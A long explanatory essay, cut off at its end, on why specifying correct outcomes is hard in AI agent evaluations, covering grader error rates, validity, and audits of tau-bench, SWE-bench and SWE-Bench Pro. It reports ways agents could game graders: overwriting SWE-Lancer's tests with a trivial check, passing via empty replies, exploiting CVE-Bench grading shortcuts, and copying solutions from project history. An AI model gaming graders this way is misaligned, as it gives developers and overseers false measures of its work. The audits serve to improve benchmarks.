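# Why it is hard to specify what counts as correct when evaluating AI agents

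## What an agent evaluation consists of and where correctness enters

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file system, a web browser or a mail account, that works towards a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. To evaluate an agent, someone gives it a task, lets it run, and then decides whether it succeeded. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to catch faults before release. Companies use them to decide whether an agent is fit for a particular job, and AI laboratories also use the scores as rewards in training. All of these uses depend on the scores being right. Deciding whether the agent succeeded takes little thought for arithmetic or a database lookup. For a report, a financial model or a legal memo, it can take more work than the rest of the evaluation, and many people who build evaluations consider it the hardest part of the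 job.

### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a company buys laboratory supplies under a three-year contract. The contract renews for another three years unless the company gives notice at least ninety days before it ends. An agent receives the contract, two later amendments, two years of invoices and a folder of correspondence, with instructions to read the contract and write a two-page briefing on whether to renew. The head of purchasing will read the briefing and decide.

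*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), calls this a *task*: a single test case with instructions, a starting environment (here, the folder of documents) and success criteria. Each attempt is a *trial*. Evaluators usually run several trials because the same agent will write a different briefing each time. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and their results. The *outcome* is the state of the environment, or the product delivered, when the trial ends. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the contract case, the outcome is the finished briefing, while the transcript also shows whether the agent ever opened the second amendment.

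The *grader* is whatever decides the mark. Evaluators often also prepare a *reference solution*, a known good answer that proves the task is possible and that they can compare outputs with. Here it might be a briefing by an experienced buyer.

Most of an agent evaluation is routine. Free software can start an agent in a clean environment, give it the documents, record what it does and repeat the trial any number of times. Running the agent is also cheap. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 24 tasks typical of junior investment bankers, such as valuing a company or modelling a merger. The tasks came from a benchmark whose tasks take a banker five hours on average. The 24 runs cost $14.36 in model fees, or about 60 cents each.

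Marking them took much more. Each task came with a *rubric*, a written list of criteria by which to score an output, and the rubrics ran from 67 to 128 criteria. Two practising bankers judged all 2,464 criteria against the spreadsheets and slides that the agents had produced, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Once a rubric exists, applying it need not be expensive: the paper's own automated grader worked through all 24 tasks for $9.81. Most of the labour goes into producing the rubric and the material around it. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, which describes the underlying benchmark of 100 tasks, report that 172 bankers spent over 5,700 hours on it. That is some 57 hours for each five-hour task, although the figure includes doing the tasks, reviewing them and drafting others that never made it into the benchmark. (Both papers come from Handshake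 AI, which recruits experts for this kind of work and so has an interest in the demand for it.)

Writing reference answers and rubrics takes a lot of work in other professions too. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) has 20 financial workflows with six tasks each, and preparing the case files, reference answers and rubrics took about 1,200 person-hours. For each open-ended legal task in *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts worked in turn on the reference answer and rubric, at $44.10 to $73.50 per expert. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), even a short task similar to the contract briefing, explaining how and when warrant agreements expire, has 14 criteria.

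### Three kinds of grader

Graders are programs, language models or people, and many evaluations combine them.

A program can check that the briefing exists, that it fits on two pages and that it contains the last date for giving notice. Such checks are fast, cheap to run and repeatable, and when one gives a wrong result, the cause is easy to find. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, rates code as the most objective method and the least flexible. For example, if the program searches for "2 October" and the agent writes "ninety days before the contract ends on 31 December", a correct briefing fails. Anthropic describes a grader that marked down the answer "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". A simple program also cannot determine whether the recommendation follows from the invoices.

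A *judge model*, meaning a language model used as a grader, can check a criterion such as "states the deadline for giving notice correctly" however the briefing phrases the deadline. It can also attempt criteria that code cannot check, such as whether the briefing weighs the cost of changing supplier. But it costs more than code, may return different verdicts on the same document, and needs calibration, which means that people have to compare its verdicts with those of human experts and adjust it. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, say that a judge model needs a hundred or more hand-labelled examples and weekly maintenance. A judge model's accuracy depends on what it has to check. The most accurate of the four automated graders that Dücker and colleagues compared was wrong on 9.2% of the banking criteria overall. It was wrong on 4.8% of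 those that required confirming a stated figure, about 15% of those that required tracing a value from one part of the deliverable to another, and 16% of those on visual presentation.

Evaluators still use human experts as the standard for checking the other two. An experienced buyer can notice that the briefing never mentions the supplier's late deliveries, even if no one listed them as a criterion. But experts are slow and expensive, and they do not always agree. On the banking tasks, the two bankers had detailed criteria and gave the same verdict 92.1% of the time.

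Anthropic advises grading with code where possible, with judge models where necessary, and with people sparingly, as a check on the other two. Choosing a grader determines who or what applies the standard of success, but someone still has to define that standard.

### Acceptable outcomes and two kinds of error

The *acceptable set* is all the outcomes that the people entitled to judge a task would accept. For the contract briefing, this set is very large because it includes every wording and every sensible order of topics. It may well include opposite recommendations, since one good briefing could argue for renewing at a lower price and another for giving notice and inviting bids. The reference solution is only one member of the set, so a briefing can differ from it in every sentence and still be acceptable.

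A grader also divides outcomes into those it passes and those it fails, and its division may differ from the experts' in two ways. It may pass an outcome outside the acceptable set, which is a *false pass*, or fail one inside the set, which is a *false fail*. An evaluation is valid if a pass means the work was done, and this depends largely on how rare these two errors are.

The two errors can also hide each other. Let *a* be the share of bad outcomes that a grader passes, *b* the share of good outcomes that it fails, and *p* the agent's true success rate. The reported success rate is then

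reported rate = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *p*

which follows from the error model that Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set out for the automatic checkers used in training. If *a* and *b* are both 20% and the agent truly succeeds half the time, the reported rate is exactly 50%, although one mark in five is wrong. A better agent with a true rate of 70% would score 62% under the same grader, so a real gap of 20 points shrinks to 12.

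Each type of grader tends to err in one direction. Reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find that rule-based answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, that software tests err mostly by passing wrong programs, and that judge models lean towards accepting. In one comparison on mathematics problems, a rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, while a judge model passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. There are exceptions, such as a model-based checker that rejected 39.2% of correct responses and passed only 2.0% of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on its type. These error rates come from problems with known answers. For a task without an answer key, such as writing a briefing, someone must work out which responses are acceptable before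 anyone can count a grader's errors.

Every grader only approximates the acceptable set, using a finite number of checks such as a few assertions in code, a hundred criteria in a rubric, or whatever a particular reader happens to look for. Human reviewers are limited in this way too. When Lau and colleagues asked bankers to review deliverables without a fixed list of checks, different bankers pointed out different flaws in the same files.

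A missing check lets bad work through, and even careful reviewers can overlook it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example from software in which the task was to find the elements that two lists share. The written specification required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. Similarly, if the rubric for the contract briefing required only that statements about the contract be accurate, a briefing of one true sentence would pass.

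Adding checks is the obvious remedy, but it has a cost. If a briefing must meet every criterion to pass, each new criterion can only shrink the set of briefings that do. A requirement to recommend a cap on price rises would catch some careless work. It would also fail the briefing that makes a sound case for leaving the supplier altogether. (Many rubrics add up points instead of demanding that every criterion be met, which alters the arithmetic but still leaves someone to choose the criteria.)

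### The bottleneck argument

The view that specifying success is the hard part appears in several forms. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) instructs companies to begin by defining what "great" means for their own use. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, calls the validation of specifications the central bottleneck for software that AI writes. Husain and Shankar, who teach a course on evaluation to engineers and product managers, warn companies against handing the analysis of failures to outsiders. Put together, their reasoning comes to this:

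1. An open-ended task has many acceptable outcomes.
2. A grader needs an explicit standard that separates those outcomes from the rest.
3. That standard depends on the purposes of particular people, who have left part of it unstated.
4. Those people change the standard as they see outputs.
5. So the standard has to be worked out by those people or with them, and nobody can buy it ready-made.

Some benchmark builders already allow for more than one correct answer. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of everyday research tasks, the rubrics for recommendations test whether an answer meets the user's constraints and compares the options in depth, so different recommendations can pass. Expert reviewers for *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, consider valid alternative solutions as a separate item when they review each rubric. Agents also find solutions that nobody foresaw. Anthropic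 describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed the task as written but found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result.

The second premise is about graders that lack the experts' background and so need an explicit standard. A head of purchasing could grade the briefing without written criteria. A program applies only the checks someone has coded, and a judge model relies on the text of the criteria, what it learned in training and any guidance the evaluators add. Dücker and colleagues found that some of their banking criteria depended on knowledge that the wording left out, such as the conventions for positive and negative signs in accounts. People also need an explicit standard if several of them are to grade consistently. Anthropic notes that two engineers can read the same initial specification and form different ideas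 of how the agent should handle unusual cases.

On the third premise, Anthropic observes that what counts as comprehensive or well sourced differs between a market scan, the vetting of an acquisition and a scientific report. It can also differ within one company. The finance director may want the briefing to show what the company would owe if prices rise, while the laboratory manager cares whether deliveries would stop during a change of supplier. The company may also intend to close the laboratory in eighteen months, which would make another three-year term a bad idea however good the price. If nobody put that plan in the folder, it will be missing from both the instructions and any rubric that an outsider writes from them.

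Much smaller requests also leave things out. "Remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 can mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. Lahiri uses this example to argue that only the user can judge whether a specification is correct. According to *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025), even a faithful translation of a request into formal logic will usually admit more programs than the user wants, because the request left out some of the intent.

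The fourth premise is that what people count as correct can change over time. Husain and Shankar hold that people need to see what a system produces before they can state their requirements properly, and they cite research on *criteria drift*, graders' tendency to change their criteria as they grade. A head of purchasing might ask for a thorough summary of a contract, receive three, and realise that a clear deadline for acting matters much more than the summary. OpenAI's guide likewise has teams review 50 to 100 outputs from an early version of a system to learn how it fails.

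The conclusion depends on the third and fourth premises. If only the first two were true, a supplier with enough purchasing experts could write a good rubric for contract briefings and sell it to every company that buys laboratory supplies. If the third and fourth are also true, the job falls to the people who will use the work, because part of the standard is private to them and they discover some of it only by reading outputs. They can still have help, though. Husain and Shankar allow a company to hire outside specialists, provided that they act as its own domain experts, and OpenAI wants technical staff and domain experts to share the job.

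## When a pass mark means that the task was done

A company that reads that an agent passed 80% of its tasks will probably conclude that the agent can do this kind of work four times out of five. That conclusion assumes that a pass mark means the agent did the task, a condition that *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls *outcome validity*. It also assumes that doing the task shows the agent has the ability being tested, which the paper calls *task validity*.

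### Task validity and outcome validity

An evaluation has outcome validity if the grader passes a trial when, and only when, the agent did the task. It has task validity if an agent can pass the task when, and only when, it has the ability being tested.

If someone left an experienced buyer's finished briefing in the folder with the supply contract, an agent could copy it and pass. The grader would be right to pass it because the briefing is good, but the pass would not show that the agent can read a contract, so task validity fails. Task validity also fails if the second amendment is missing from the folder, because then even a very able agent cannot get the terms right. Outcome validity fails if the grader only searches for the notice deadline, because it will pass a briefing that has the right date even if everything else in it is wrong.

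Zhu and colleagues found both kinds of failure in published benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare agents. One of these benchmarks, tau-bench, tests customer service. A language model plays a customer, the agent handles the request under a written company policy, and the grader mainly compares the final database with the expected one. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should stay unchanged. An agent that sends only empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks without knowing any ticketing rules. This is a failure of task validity.

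KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast programs for graphics processors, had a problem with outcome validity. Its grader ran each program on arrays of random numbers and compared the results with those of a correct program. But it never varied the arrays' shape or their layout in memory, so programs that broke on other shapes could pass.

It is not always clear whether an evaluation fails on task validity or outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues introduce the silent airline agent as a failure of task validity and later list it under their checks for outcome validity. Either classification can be defended until someone decides what counts as completing the task. If the agent only has to leave the database in the right state, it completed the task, and the task is a poor test of ability. If it also has to tell the customer why the airline refuses, it did not complete the task, and the grader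 missed that.

### What grading errors do to a score

The formula given earlier for the reported success rate, *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *p*, is about outcome validity. It adds the true successes that the grader passes, *p*(1 − *b*), to the failures that it wrongly passes, (1 − *p*)*a*.

If a grader fails 20% of good outcomes and passes 5% of bad ones, an agent with a true success rate of 90% scores 72.5% (0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.05). An agent with a true rate of 95% scores 76.25%, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 3.75. A perfect agent would score only 80%.

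The smaller gap is also harder to detect. If trials are independent, telling these two agents apart takes roughly five times as many trials as it would with a perfect grader, both because the gap is narrower and because pass rates nearer 50% vary more from run to run. The grader's mistakes also make up a larger share of the better agent's reported failures, about 80% for the 95% agent compared with 65% for the 90% agent. As agents improve, the same grader can therefore go from good enough to misleading.

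If *a* and *b* were known, one could calculate the true rate from the reported one. But a single pair of error rates is a simplification, because the rates differ between tasks and between agents. On some faulty tasks, every correct attempt is marked as a failure, so running more trials does not average out the error. The false-pass rate depends on how an agent fails. On the impossible airline requests, an agent that does nothing always passes, while one that tries to help and wrongly changes the ticket fails.

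### The 2025 audit of ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checks for task validity include whether the evaluators clear leftover files between trials, whether the agent can reach the answers, and whether an automatic solver can complete the task. The checks for outcome validity depend on the grader. For example, a program that searches for a phrase should accept equivalent wordings and not reward an agent for listing every possible answer. The last part of the checklist covers how openly the developers report known weaknesses.

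They applied the checklist to ten benchmarks as they stood in mid-2025. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. On the tau-bench airline tasks, the silent agent scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, scored 35%. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software work, the tests were in a password-protected archive on a file system that the agent could write to. The archive's files could be listed and overwritten without the password, so an agent could replace the tests with a check that one equals one and score 100% without completing any task.

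CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications, and it had two such faults. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The grader checked the database's log for the pause command, so agents could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if it never ran. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. Another attack required the agent to trick an application into contacting a forbidden server, but the agent could pass by contacting the server itself. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because agents kept passing this test. Closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%.

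These numbers measure different things. The 38% and the 100% are what an idle or a cheating agent could score, and the audit does not show that ordinary agents earned their marks that way. The CVE-Bench figures come from regrading real attempts, as does a 31-point overstatement that the audit found in KernelBench. Some errors lowered scores instead. In OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, 13 of the 46 browser tasks had broken because the websites had changed, which lowered one leading agent's score on those tasks by 28 points.

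### Repairs to tau-bench

Developers have since partly repaired the benchmark versions that the audit describes. Zhu and colleagues fixed the faults in CVE-Bench themselves. The record of repairs to tau-bench is longer and shows how much judgment goes into them.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every airline and retail task by hand. They estimated that faults capped scores at about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail ones, the kind of ceiling the formula predicts. They found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked necessary information. For instance, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one.

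Other tasks had wrong reference solutions. One required the agent to give a passenger a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the airline's policy allows this only after the passenger changes or cancels the booking, and this passenger wanted to do neither. In another task, the reference solution was correct but too narrow, so a new booking with no checked bags passed while the same booking with three free checked bags failed.

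Cuadron and colleagues published their corrections as tau-bench Verified. Sierra, the company that maintains tau-bench, has since built fixes from Amazon's audit and from Anthropic into its *𝜏³-Bench*. When Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted the revised benchmark into Japanese for *J-tau*, they found that 6 of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 retail tasks were still impossible or had an answer that an agent could match only by luck.

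Reviewers disagree on how many of the original airline tasks were faulty, and much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists 24 of the 50 as having known problems and offers a cleaned set of the other 26. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) counts only 8 of the 50 as invalid, because it includes only tasks where the Verified version changed an expected action or substantially rewrote the instructions.

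On at least one rule, two careful teams corrected the same benchmark in opposite directions, unless the retail policy itself changed between their reviews. Cuadron and colleagues read the policy as forbidding a customer to exchange an item for an identical one, and they corrected a reference solution that had allowed it. Yano and colleagues judged that the policy contained no such rule, and they changed three tasks to allow the exchange where the agent had been expected to refuse it.

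### Correct work that graders mark wrong

Anthropic reports that such faults lowered the score of its model Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. The model first scored 42%. A researcher at the company then found the over-precise grader that rejected "96.12", along with ambiguous instructions and tasks with a random element that made exact reproduction impossible. After the team fixed these problems and ran the model in a less restrictive scaffold (the software through which a model uses its tools), it scored 95%. Anthropic does not report how much of the 53-point gain came from the scaffold, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to fixing bad grading.

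Because of cases like this, the company's staff do not trust a score until someone has read some of the transcripts. They also assume that a task is probably broken if no strong model passes it in many trials. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, offers some support for this assumption. Its maintainers changed 28 tasks, including one whose instructions specified one dialect of a database language while its tests required another. Afterwards, no unsolved tasks remained.

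Claude Opus 4.5 failed the flight-booking test mentioned earlier by using a loophole that served the customer better. This result is harder to classify. If the customer decides what is acceptable, it was a false fail. The airline might disagree, since a company that learns of a loophole in its policy may want its agents to stop using it. The transcript shows what the model did, but someone still has to decide whether to judge it from the customer's point of view or the airline's.

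Physics might avoid these problems, since a calculation has a right answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. A world expert could typically solve each one in about a day or less. To avoid disputes over equivalent formulas, they added specific values to the questions so that the answers could be numbers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 of the 50 right.

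Chandra and colleagues initially gave the model lower marks, thinking it had made mistakes on several more problems. When they asked the experts who had supplied these problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with the model's. Two other problems didn't specify a convention. The team noticed this only after the final runs, and the answer key now accepts the conventions the agents chose. Even the model's one remaining failure is debatable. That problem, which no agent solved, asks for the equation behind a given curve, and its intended solution involves some play on the question's wording.

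A larger audit suggests that this problem is not limited to one collection. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026), physicists examined 308 apparent errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol across six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference solutions, 95 to graders that had rejected correct answers, and 19 to the model. On one benchmark, PHYBench, the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6), although it equals the reference solution of √6*P*/18.

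The model was at fault in only 6% of cases partly because of how the physicists chose the cases. For four of the six benchmarks, they looked only at questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, which are more likely to be broken. An audit of failures also cannot find false passes, so its corrections mostly raise scores. The same caution applies to the corrected solutions in TheoPhysEval, because the model's apparent mistakes prompted the experts to look again.

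Experts in physics could settle a dispute by redoing the calculation, but there may be no such calculation when an agent and an experienced buyer disagree about whether to renew a supply contract.

### Errors that favour one agent over another

Several of the documented faults affected some agents more than others, which can change how the agents rank. If a grader had the same error rates for every agent, it would shrink the differences between their scores but would normally keep their order. The order would reverse only if the rate of passing failed work and the rate of failing correct work added up to more than 100%.

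In some tasks, METR, an organisation that measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete, instructed agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so an agent could follow the instruction and still fail. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction, including Claude, lost marks, and models that ignored the stated target did better.

The scores below, all in per cent, show that corrections can change some results much more than others. The tau-bench figures come from Cuadron and colleagues and the PHYBench figures from Ansari and colleagues.

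| Benchmark | Model | Original score | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 |
| tau-bench, airline | Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3 | 58.5 |
| tau-bench, airline | GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 |
| PHYBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 89.9 |
| PHYBench | Claude Fable 5 | 39.5 | 87.6 |
| PHYBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5 | 90.2 |

In both cases the model in last place moved to first. The tau-bench reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 50 tasks and three runs, the original scores were so close that chance could have decided their order. The corrections also included fuller instructions, which may have helped some models more than others. On PHYBench, a 20-point lead for Gemini over GPT-5.6 Sol disappeared. The grader compared the form of the formulas, so it presumably gave lower scores to models that wrote correct answers in a different form from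 the reference. The corrected scores leave out 13 of the original 100 questions, too few to account for the change.

A ranking can go wrong even after grading, when the software adds up the marks. Yano and colleagues found that tau-bench treated empty replies and garbled tool calls as technical faults. The software retried up to three times and, if the fault persisted, dropped the trial from the score. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended 75 of its 150 airline trials with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 85.3%. When they counted the dropped trials as failures, the small model's score fell to 28.7%.

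## Software tests as a definition of correct work

Correctness should be easier to define for software than for any other skilled work. A computer can run a program and compare the result with the expected one, whereas judging a contract briefing takes someone who knows the business. Programmers were writing such tests decades before language models existed. Software is therefore a hard test for the view that specification is the bottleneck.

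Running a test shows whether a program passes it, but not whether the test checks for the right behavior. Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s.

### The test oracle problem

A *test oracle* is a procedure that separates a program's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour. The oracle for a program that squares numbers can simply multiply the input by itself and compare the results. But when a program plans delivery routes through a thousand towns, nobody may know the best route in advance, and the program was usually written to find it. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) calls such programs "non-testable", along with programs whose output a person could check in principle but not with reasonable effort.

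*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed research on how to determine whether software behaves correctly. Researchers had spent nearly four decades on tools that generate test inputs, with much success. But generated inputs are of little use until someone knows what the software should do with each of them. The paper therefore called the lack of automatic oracles, which check whether the software's behavior is correct, a significant bottleneck in testing, a point others have since made about evaluating AI agents.

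"The Oracle Problem in Software Testing: A Survey" covers 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 on test oracles, which are ways of deciding whether a program behaved correctly. In 317 of these, the oracle came from a formal specification. Another 245 derived it from something else, such as an earlier version of the program, and 76 relied on behavior that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. Only 56 dealt with having no automatic oracle, although most testers in industry were in that position and had to check results by hand.

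A partial oracle can detect some faults even when the tester doesn't know the correct answer. For example, the shortest route between two towns should be equally long in both directions if there are no one-way streets, and opening a new road cannot make the shortest route longer. A program that breaks either rule has a fault, but a program that obeys both can still be wrong, as it would be if it gave every distance as zero.

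To describe how an oracle can go wrong, Barr and colleagues compare it with an imaginary one, the *ground truth*, that always gives the right answer. Write D(*a*) if the real oracle accepts a behaviour *a*, and G(*a*) if the ground truth accepts it. The oracle is then

sound if D(*a*) implies G(*a*), and

complete if G(*a*) implies D(*a*).

A test oracle is sound if it never passes incorrect behavior and complete if it never fails correct behavior. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Barr and colleagues say that an oracle generally cannot be both. They allow one exception, on what they call purely philosophical grounds: if correctness is whatever a human judge decides, the judge cannot be wrong. People are also the last resort in practice when no automatic oracle is available, because they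 may know about unwritten expectations and norms.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, gets its oracles from the history of real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects hosted on GitHub, a site where developers share and discuss code. Each task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or change request that the project's developers have since resolved. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must produce a *patch*, a set of changes to the code.

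A developer originally resolved the issue in a *pull request*, a proposed patch that the project's *maintainers* review and, if they approve it, merge into the main code. Pull requests often include new tests. SWE-bench uses the merged patch as its reference solution and the project's tests as its grader.

The grader runs two sets of tests that the agent cannot see, and the agent's patch must pass every test in both. The first set contains tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, which should show whether the agent resolved the issue. The second contains tests that passed both before and after the fix, which should show whether the agent broke anything else. In the oracle survey's terms, both sets are derived oracles, the first derived from the merged fix and the second from the program's earlier behaviour.

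This arrangement is attractive because every task comes with a real problem, a solution that developers accepted, and existing checks, so nobody has to write a rubric. But the checks can require behavior that isn't described in the issue. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. An agent might reasonably make the setting work, but the hidden test requires a warning that the setting is deprecated, in exact wording that includes two version numbers. The developers settled on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent cannot see.

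To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen a set of 1,699. Three developers independently rated each task's faults from 0 to 3, and OpenAI dropped the task if any of them rated a fault 2 or higher. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for an underspecified issue and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. Counting other faults, OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

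GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Easier tasks might explain some of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

AI companies adopted SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of coding ability and reported their scores on it when they released new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark, and published its findings on 23 February in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

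The audit covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or person.

In 49 of the 82 cases, the tests were too narrow. They required specific implementation details and so rejected code that worked. In 26, the tests were too wide, because they checked for functions that the description never mentioned. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

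Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. This is the better figure for judging the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only the tasks most likely to be faulty. It is also a minimum, since nobody audited the other 362 tasks. o3's consistent success on them suggests that a correct solution can pass their tests, but the tests might also accept incorrect ones.

An agent that solved every task except the 82 would score 83.6%, so the best models, at 80.9%, had little room left to improve. But 83.6% is not a strict limit, since GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen the solutions in training.

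One of the narrow tests concerns pylint, a tool that checks Python code. A user wanted its diagrams of a program to take account of type hints, which are programmers' notes on whether a value is text, a number or something else. The user gave a short example and asked for "something like" a certain label in the output. The developer who made the change wrote part of it as a new function named get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name. If an agent's patch has no function of that name in the right file, the test file fails to load and none of its tests run, so the agent fails even if its diagrams are exactly what the user asked for.

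The example of a wide test comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. One of its functions finds whole numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ and a given number *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *a* is a multiple of *p*, zero is one of the answers, but a user reported that the function left it out. The developer who fixed this dealt with two other issues in the same pull request and also extended the function to values of *p* that are not prime. The benchmark's description mentions only the missing zero, but its tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the fix described but failed the tests for the other two issues.

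Both faults are easy to repair. Someone could name the function in the instructions and delete the tests for the two unmentioned issues. Finding the faults is harder. Three developers reviewed each of these tasks in 2024, and any one of them could reject a task, but at least 82 faulty tasks still passed review.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 problems from 41 actively maintained projects, chosen to be harder and closer to commercial work. The benchmark also adds a list of requirements to each issue, including details of the reference solution that the tests might depend on. This should prevent failures like the one over get_annotation.

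A day after the recommendation, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many tests barely checked the requested feature. For example, one task was to let people register on NodeBB, a program for running web forums, with an invitation but no email address. The tests always supplied an email address, so they never checked whether people could register without one.

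Another task came from flipt, a tool that switches software features on and off. Its developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and their tests contained the same mistake. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test requires false. The developers later corrected this, but the benchmark kept the old tests. An agent that implements the operator correctly therefore fails, and the reference solution is itself incorrect.

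OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, on 8 July 2026. It covered the 731 tasks that Scale AI had made public, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter used the instructions, tests and past attempts to flag 286 tasks as suspicious. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish requirements that an agent could work out from those it could only guess. A researcher made the final decision. The audit found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks.

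Five experienced engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They judged each task from its instructions, tests and reference solution before looking at the automatic analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it.

The audit sorted the faults into four kinds. The pylint problem is an example of *overly strict tests*, and the sympy problem is an example of *underspecified prompts*. *Misleading prompts* point the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which the instructions asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. These three faults tend to cause correct work to fail. *Low-coverage tests* check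 so little of the feature that an incomplete fix can pass.

The best agent scored 80.3% on the benchmark, passing about 587 tasks, although the engineers judged only 482 to be sound. It must therefore have passed at least 105 tasks that they considered broken. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, but the engineers named them as the main fault in only about 69 tasks. In the remaining passes, the agent met a requirement that its instructions omitted or contradicted.

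An agent that passes a "broken" task may have guessed the answer from the project's conventions, remembered it from training, or looked it up. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings in June because, according to The Decoder, some models had copied the correct solution from the project's record of past changes. A task that is "broken" in OpenAI's sense therefore gives an unreliable mark, but agents don't always fail it.

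OpenAI did not say which tasks it had judged broken, so other researchers cannot easily check its 30% figure, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail that lists the hidden requirements in the tests and gives a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The Decoder's report includes no response from Scale AI. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter said they raised the matter in the benchmark's repository and got no reply.

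### Tests written to check one change

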